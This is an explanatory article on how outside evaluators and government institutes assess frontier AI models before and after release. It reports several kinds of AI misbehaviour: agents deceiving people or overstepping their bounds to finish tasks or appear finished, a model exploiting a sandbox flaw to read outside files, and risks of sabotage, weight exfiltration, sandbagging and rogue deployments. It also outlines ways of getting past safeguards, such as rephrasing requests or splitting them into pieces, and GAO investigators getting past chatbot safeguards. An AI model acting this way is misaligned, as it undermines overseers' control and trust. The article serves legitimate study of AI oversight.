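# Third-party evaluators and government institutes in the pre-deployment assessment of frontier AI

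## Pre-deployment assessment and the bodies that do it

Pre-deployment assessment is the examination of an artificial intelligence model, its safeguards or its developer before the model is released to the public. The term is mostly used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, trained by a small number of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Examiners look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. They also try to break the safeguards, which are the filters and refusals meant to keep ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

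Developers do most pre-deployment assessment themselves. Since 2023 they have let private evaluators do some of it, and since 2024 government institutes as well. Private evaluators are nonprofits or firms that belong to neither a developer nor a government.

The basic tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, researchers give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Newer models can work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Scores on these tasks depend partly on the software around the model, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the harness. A model that fails a long task in a bare harness may finish it in one that saves its progress and retries failed steps.

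### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example because its *System Card* (2026) sets out the events in order.

Anthropic trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned from a huge quantity of web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant that behaves roughly as the company wants. During training, Anthropic saved copies of the model, which it calls snapshots but which are usually called checkpoints. Checkpoints matter a good deal to outside testers because an early one may lack abilities that the finished product has.

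Developers also make a helpful-only model, a version without refusals and similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. Testers need this version because if a model refuses every question about viruses, they cannot tell whether it knows the answers, and somebody might later get past the refusals.

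Many current models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ordinary users often cannot see this text, but OpenAI has shown it to several outside testers so that they could look for scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Some of this behaviour might not show in the answers.

Anthropic began internal deployment of Mythos Preview, meaning use of the model inside the company, on 24 February 2026, well before the public heard about it. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The system card, dated 7 April, reports that early internal versions took some problematic actions.

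A test that finishes the day before public release can still come late. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tried testing models on a schedule that doesn't depend on launch dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

Developers also run their own tests alongside internal use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess what the model can do. The result shapes their second assessment, which covers the mitigations, the measures that reduce the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical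 or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the general-access version, as on the previous model.

Outside evaluators mostly become involved at this stage, while the company's own testing is still going on or nearly done. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks from cyberattack, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the later release, it engaged outsiders to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on their safety practices, that assessors of its o3 model got early checkpoints and then the final launch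 candidates. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Besides having outsiders run tests, OpenAI asks them to review its methods, and it invites subject experts to try the model on problems from their own field. Before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

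The results go into the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic states that its own staff ran most of the evaluations. Outside evaluators' findings appear in the sections on each risk, usually as summarized by the developer. Some evaluators publish their full reports separately. According to NPR, system cards can give little detail about the methods behind the results.

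The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, although its own safety policy did not require this. Outside results contributed to the overall risk assessment, but Anthropic made the decision.

### The outside bodies

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by the estimate that Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR.

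METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and usage credits from developers. Apollo Research tests for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Transluce, also a nonprofit, researches AI and evaluates models. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work within the company.

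Other testers are more specialised or more plainly commercial. Irregular tests models for hacking ability, and OpenAI lists it among its external cybersecurity partners. The nonprofit SecureBio covers biology. Faculty is an AI firm within the consulting company Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

The two main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and older documents use that name. They test frontier models for risks to security and the public. CAISI's legal footing is a weak point in the American arrangement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill of June 2026 that would formally authorise the centre and give it $100 million a year.

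Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 to design and promote audits of AI companies. It is often listed with organizations that test models, though it was not set up to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and practices using non-public information. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Brundage called it a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI* and wrote that it was "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though it planned to run pilot audits. AVERI does not appear to have published the results of one yet.

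AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and calls for evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily.

### The first tests, 2023 to 2024

Private testing of unreleased frontier models began with ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. In the first half of 2023, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release to see whether the models could act autonomously in dangerous ways.

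These tests came to be seen as the first audits of frontier AI, a description METR has rejected. It calls them informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. The team also lacked the access a proper evaluation would have needed.

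OpenAI had admitted as much in the GPT-4 system card, in a passage that METR quotes. ARC had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a chosen task to see what they might become able to do. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had helped limit the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that ARC would need to fine-tune the final model itself and run experiments on it before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's risky emergent capabilities, but GPT-4 launched before that work was done.

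Many people concerned with AI safety assumed that METR had a standing arrangement to see models before release, but by mid-2024 it appeared to have had no special access since its first tests. The public record showed only one recent case of a developer giving a specialist evaluation organisation access before deployment, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI minimal access to a model.

Developers also brought in outsiders on looser terms. Google DeepMind gave a few external groups some weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups could turn its safety filters down or off, but could only send the model inputs and read the outputs. Some worked on it full time, others one to three days a week. An expert can find real problems in a few days of probing, but that differs from running a large set of tests that a specialist team has spent thousands of hours building.

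Confidential work could have escaped notice, but METR's published list of evaluations shows the same pattern. It has no reports between the one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and the one on GPT-4o in August 2024. From then until September 2026, it has eleven reports in partnership with a developer and three on Chinese models with no company involved. Partnership did not always mean a test before launch, since GPT-4o had already been out for about three months, but the change is still large. OpenAI's account of collaborating with a range of external partners ever since GPT-4 therefore suggests slightly more continuity than there was, at least with METR.

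### Why have outsiders at all

The usual argument for outside assessment is that AI companies should not grade their own homework, the idea under which Fortune (2026) reported AVERI's launch. Brundage thinks this holds whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. Electricity was an ordinary technology, and industries still grew up around making electrical products safe. A developer has money and reputation at stake in a launch. Even with the best intentions, people who built a model and designed its tests may be slow to see flaws in either. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting outside assessors.

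External assessment has produced some concrete gains. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its researchers fine-tuned a version toward dangerous biological and cyber abilities to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Outside reviewers criticised the method, and OpenAI changed the final procedure as a result. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner observed the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it. Both accounts come from the developers, who had every reason to pick examples that make external assessment look good, but the changes and the incident are specific enough to be some evidence that it helps.

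The gpt-oss case also provides the best argument on the other side. OpenAI asked for a review of its methods because the experiments required infrastructure and expertise that few outside the major developers have. An outside team with less computing power, less time and less practice with the model can easily miss an ability that the company's own staff would find, and its clean result may then falsely reassure people. The tests also have weaknesses no matter who runs them. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings in which researchers tested the model.

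The value of an outside assessment depends on who does the testing, what they test, how much of the model and the company they can see, and how independent they are of the developer that gave them access. In 2023, ARC Evals ran a pilot assessment on early versions of GPT-4, without fine-tuning, under a non-disclosure agreement.

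## Evaluating a model, assessing a developer and auditing its claims

METR had good reason not to call its 2023 tests audits. An evaluation measures something about a model, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. Deciding whether that share is dangerous takes judgement, because the danger also depends on the safeguards around the model, who can use it, and what the company would do if something went wrong. An auditor has the narrower job of checking whether a developer's claim is true or whether the developer meets a required standard.

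People in the field use these words loosely, but METR sorts its own work along roughly these lines, into model evaluations, reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and risk assessments that METR makes itself.

A developer can judge a risk correctly but misapply its own rules. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on the dangers from its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had by then crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself.

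For that review, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and a good deal of other internal data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the same document, draws only on Anthropic's internal report. Both count as external reviews by METR, and a reader who skips the notes on access could easily assume that METR had the same access for each.

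Outside evaluators also differ in what they examine. In 2023 ARC Evals examined models. A team that tests safeguards checks whether an attacker can get past the filters, which a model's score on a chemistry exam doesn't measure. Other teams examine a whole company: the models it runs internally, what those models have permission to do, and who can stop them.

The timing of an assessment depends mostly on what is being assessed. Outside evaluators can schedule tests of a model or its safeguards around the launch. A company has no launch date, so METR assesses companies periodically. Outside evaluators could also assess a model before the company's staff start using it, though Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview itself at that stage.

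### What AVERI means by an audit

AVERI's January 2026 paper describes in detail what an audit of an AI company would involve. It has 48 authors, who did not all endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might well do some of the auditing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditors as those who verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, both of which require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verifying means confirming that something specific is true, such as how much computing power went into a training run. The standards matter because a company could otherwise pass by claiming very little.

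The definition covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- people misusing the system on purpose
- the system doing harm that nobody intended
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence

Slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they lean on AI, fall outside it.

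The paper is a little inconsistent about whether anyone has audited frontier AI yet. It describes such auditing as nonexistent at the end of 2025, but also counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits at the lowest level.

AVERI's main argument is that auditors should assess the company as a whole and treat a model only as part of it. Otherwise, an auditor can assess what she examined correctly and still misjudge the danger. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways to make one.

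A developer runs many models at once, including older checkpoints, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the flagship well controlled may have missed another model with weaker controls ("portfolio blindness"). Audit results for a single model also go out of date when staff enable a new tool or loosen a filter ("configuration drift").

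A system can also be unsafe even if its parts are safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when working as an agent that uses tools over many small steps. A company with a well-protected public interface can still have poor security for its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters. According to the paper, at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

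AVERI wants lead auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware is included partly because a company that can't explain what its chips were doing may have trained a model the auditors don't know about. Governance covers who decides on a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether people cut corners.

This is a persuasive argument against relying only on one model test, but it doesn't mean that every audit has to cover the whole company. The paper allows narrower audits and asks auditors to state what they had to assume to treat the part they saw as representative of the rest.

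### The four assurance levels

AVERI grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The grade describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so they could in principle have very high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to rely on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
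|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its usual interface, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some documents about that one system | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident and decision records; staff across several teams | That the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
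| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, including weights; training data; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

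The cost figures are AVERI's rough guesses. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical in the first half of 2026. Its dates for the higher levels, early and late 2027, are much less certain and depend on large investments starting soon after the paper's publication.

Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards stop people from getting help to make a nerve agent.

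At AAL-1, a small team gets the model for three weeks. With the filters off, the team checks that the model has enough knowledge of chemistry to be dangerous, because otherwise the safeguards would have nothing to block. It then turns the filters on and tries to get dangerous answers by rephrasing the question, inventing a story around it, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. If none of this works, the team can conclude that it found no way past the filters in three weeks. It must rely on the company's assurance that customers get the same model with the same filters.

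At AAL-2 the auditors have months. They remove the safeguards one at a time to see which matter, rerun a sample of the company's tests, and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They also read the incident records and ask staff what happened the last time somebody got past the safeguards. They could now catch a company that had published only its best test results, or one whose staff ignored alerts. They could still miss an unfiltered version of the model supplied to a single customer if it fell outside their sample.

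Auditors at AAL-3 should find that version, because they can see every version. They would also ask which employees can use the helpful-only model and how well the company protects its weights. They would then be testing whether anybody can get this help from anything the company has built, which is a broader claim than the developer's original one about one model's filters. If the company later changed the filters, the auditors' conclusion would lapse until somebody checked again.

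At AAL-4 the auditors assume the company is trying to cheat, perhaps by running an unfiltered copy of its model on chips it never declared. Several independent teams would inspect data centres at short notice and test samples of hardware for tampering. Staff could earn rewards for reporting undeclared chips. AVERI thinks such audits may be necessary if the United States and China want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

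Even then, nobody has shown that the safeguards stop this misuse. The assurance levels help remove reasons to distrust the company, but they do less to address attacks that no one has thought of. AVERI accepts that an AAL-3 audit could miss a weakness shared by the whole industry. An auditor would do better to sign a statement that the safeguards resisted the attacks tested, naming those attacks, who carried them out and over what period.

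### METR's Frontier Risk Reports

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, is the main example so far of outsiders assessing several companies instead of one model. In February and March, METR could read the chain of thought of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also reviewed non-public information about how each company used and controlled these models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but METR states that they had no editorial control over the public report itself.

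METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately do serious harm there. It borrowed its framework from criminal investigation and asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

To assess the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies what their agents did day to day. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

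To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, from private company reports, and from its own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its bounds and how deceptively it had acted. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which seems sensible given how many real incidents there were to study.

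On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded from these that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

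In a document written for its donors, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may well be true, but earlier assessments were not very rigorous. On AVERI's scale the exercise seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-3, although it covered far more than the single system AVERI has in mind for AAL-1. It lasted about two months, and METR relied partly on the companies' statements about how they had trained their models. It was also a judgement of risk, which did not require the companies to have made any particular claim.

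METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. The dates match METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only Anthropic and addresses a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR worked with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees.

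The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

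Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. It is hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, unless most of the extra work went into things that don't limit progress.

No test at release could have shown any of this, because Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up. It had finished training three of them between July and October.

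Readers must take much of the public report on trust. METR could state its top-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves about parts of the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

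### Does testing at release come too late?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the case for looking inside companies. Its argument starts with ordinary products such as cars and toys, which manufacturers test for crash safety and choking hazards before selling them. Testing before sale works for these products because they mainly endanger customers, who aren't exposed to the danger until the product is on sale.

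The next premise is that a powerful AI model can hurt people while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal the weights, or an employee could use the model for private or ideological ends. An AI agent could also pursue a goal nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control, and this could begin during training.

The argument also depends on there being a real gap between when a model becomes dangerous and when it is released. Such a gap exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

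The last premise is that a test at the end of this gap cannot prevent harm that happens during it. Some of that harm is also hard to undo. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the market, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if nobody is using the model. METR concluded that developers should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and should try to forecast those abilities before training.

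In January 2025 the part about agents was mostly a prediction, but it has held up rather well. In September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) referred to a "wave of misalignment incidents" after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training.

The risk of theft is real, but the remedy is better security. Earlier testing helps only by showing how strong that security has to be. METR also recommended securing the weights, so it seems to have recognized this. The danger from agents is a stronger reason for outsiders to assess early and repeatedly, because it depends on what permissions the agents have and who monitors them, and a company can change both in an afternoon.

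*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, draws a similar conclusion. It recommends that outside staff work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. AVERI would set the timing of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, and its training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the behaviour of its products continuously.

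### Cost, auditors, standards and the launch date

Money is the weakest objection. A million dollars is not much to a company preparing what Scripps News calls potentially the biggest initial public offering ever. Deeper audits also take more staff time and expose more secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that if only responsible developers agree to audits, they will bear the burden while careless competitors gain an advantage.

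The shortage of auditors is more serious. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly similar to what its own risk staff have. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

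Krell is a vendor commenting on the news, but the second METR exercise suggests he has a point, since METR needed about 11 weeks to study one main question at one company. AVERI proposes training academics as part-time auditors and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. It also worries that small audit firms will decline to audit the most dangerous systems, because a single lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee.

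It's also unclear what standards auditors should use. AVERI admits that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Regulations mostly require a company to have some safety policy but specify little about its contents. The auditor then holds the company to its own policy, which is easy to comply with if it's vague.

Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standard claims about risk that somebody could cleanly prove false. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of alignment, meaning whether it has the aims its developer intended, only because it learned in training to do well on those tests.

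This objection is a bigger problem for audits than for METR's exercises, which can go ahead without an agreed standard. But without one, the conclusions depend entirely on METR's judgement, and in her essay Cotra also complains about having to rely on judgement that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from inspecting much of the reasoning behind METR's November assessment. Standards will probably have to develop from many such judgements, which is a good reason to make the evidence public.

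Periodic assessment also doesn't give customers and governments what they want on launch day, which is information about the model being released. METR's first Frontier Risk Report came out about seven weeks after the exercise ended and described the models of February and March. AVERI itself warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

METR still considers tests before release likely necessary. It accepts that they can prevent a lot of harm, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or knowledge of how to build weapons spreading widely. It also still runs them, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before launch in June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report. Release expands the group of people who could misuse a model from the company's staff to anyone with an account. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, a bad test result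 after release comes too late to keep the model from people who would misuse it.

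## What government institutes test and on what terms

Government institutes concentrate on the danger that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will use a capable model once it is released. The American institute, CAISI, focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Governments know things about these subjects that private evaluators don't.

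### What a state can bring

Judging whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work requires knowing how to make one. Governments employ people with that knowledge and classify much of it. A private evaluator can hire good chemists, but it can't check a model's answers against classified information. The test itself is also sensitive, since a good test of weapons knowledge has to contain the right answers.

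CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies.

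UK AISI has similar connections. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and that in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It has tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a practice network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. This demands more of a model than a set of separate puzzles, because the model has to use what it found at one step to get through the next.

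Institutes also test safeguards because they fear misuse, and for this they need the model with and without its filters. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

A public mandate can also support covert testing. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT at a senator's request. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They encountered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to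 produce attack plans, which GAO judged largely viable.

Anthropic pointed out that GAO had run too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare the products, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The question is fair because a plan built from several sources doesn't show how much harder the work would have been without the chatbot. The audit is good evidence that experienced investigators can get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much doing so helps them.

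GAO could test covertly because anyone could already use these products. To test a model before release, a government needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer. Britain and the United States rely on consent.

### The American agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This was a change from mid-2024, when specialist evaluators had hardly any early access.

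CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding. NIST didn't list the changes, but attributed them to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan.

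On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described the terms only in general language.

| Subject | What NIST announced | What NIST left open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before public release, with further assessment and research afterwards | How many days CAISI gets before release |
| Version of the model | Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether they have to |
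| Setting | The agreements support classified testing | Which tests CAISI runs that way |
| People | Evaluators from across government may take part | Who may see a company's secrets |
| Results | Information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products | Who may publish the results |

Because the improvements are voluntary, a company could apparently learn from CAISI that its safeguards fail and release the model anyway. Government scrutiny might discourage the release, but nothing in the announced terms would prevent it.

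By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small office, including some of unreleased models. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not say how thorough the evaluations were, and an evaluation can be anything from a short set of questions to months of work.

The web page carrying the announcement was gone six days later. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended. This seems to have been right, since Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

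### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on early government access to AI models, on 2 June 2026. It sets up a procedure separate from CAISI's agreements.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses it.

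A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The developer and the government can choose them together.

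The 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is much longer than the 10 to 14 days' notice that private evaluators often get, but it is a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before that release would still be taking part.

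A company can also decline to take part at all. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed early government access and asked Congress to make it mandatory.

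The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. The government would then have to rely on CAISI's agreements to learn of the danger.

CAISI's part in the new procedure is unclear because the order doesn't name it. The commerce secretary has a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST, and BGR notes that the earlier draft lacked even this. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers thought assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing work. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

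*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects instead that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, and that the whole process is classified. If the agency set the threshold badly, no outside expert could tell. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies.

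This would add a second reviewer that takes no money from AI companies. But the centres depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, so they might be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the department.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an official's statement that the White House finished designing the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House did not publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unavailable in September. A classified threshold is defensible, because a developer or an adversary who knew the exact test could prepare for it. It's harder to see why the basic terms of a voluntary scheme, such as what a company agrees to when it joins, must also be secret.

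### CAISI since the order

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share its findings with other agencies. The officials acted amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was still in place in November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

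Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June, asking the two White House officials most involved, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the order's aim of protecting critical systems. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

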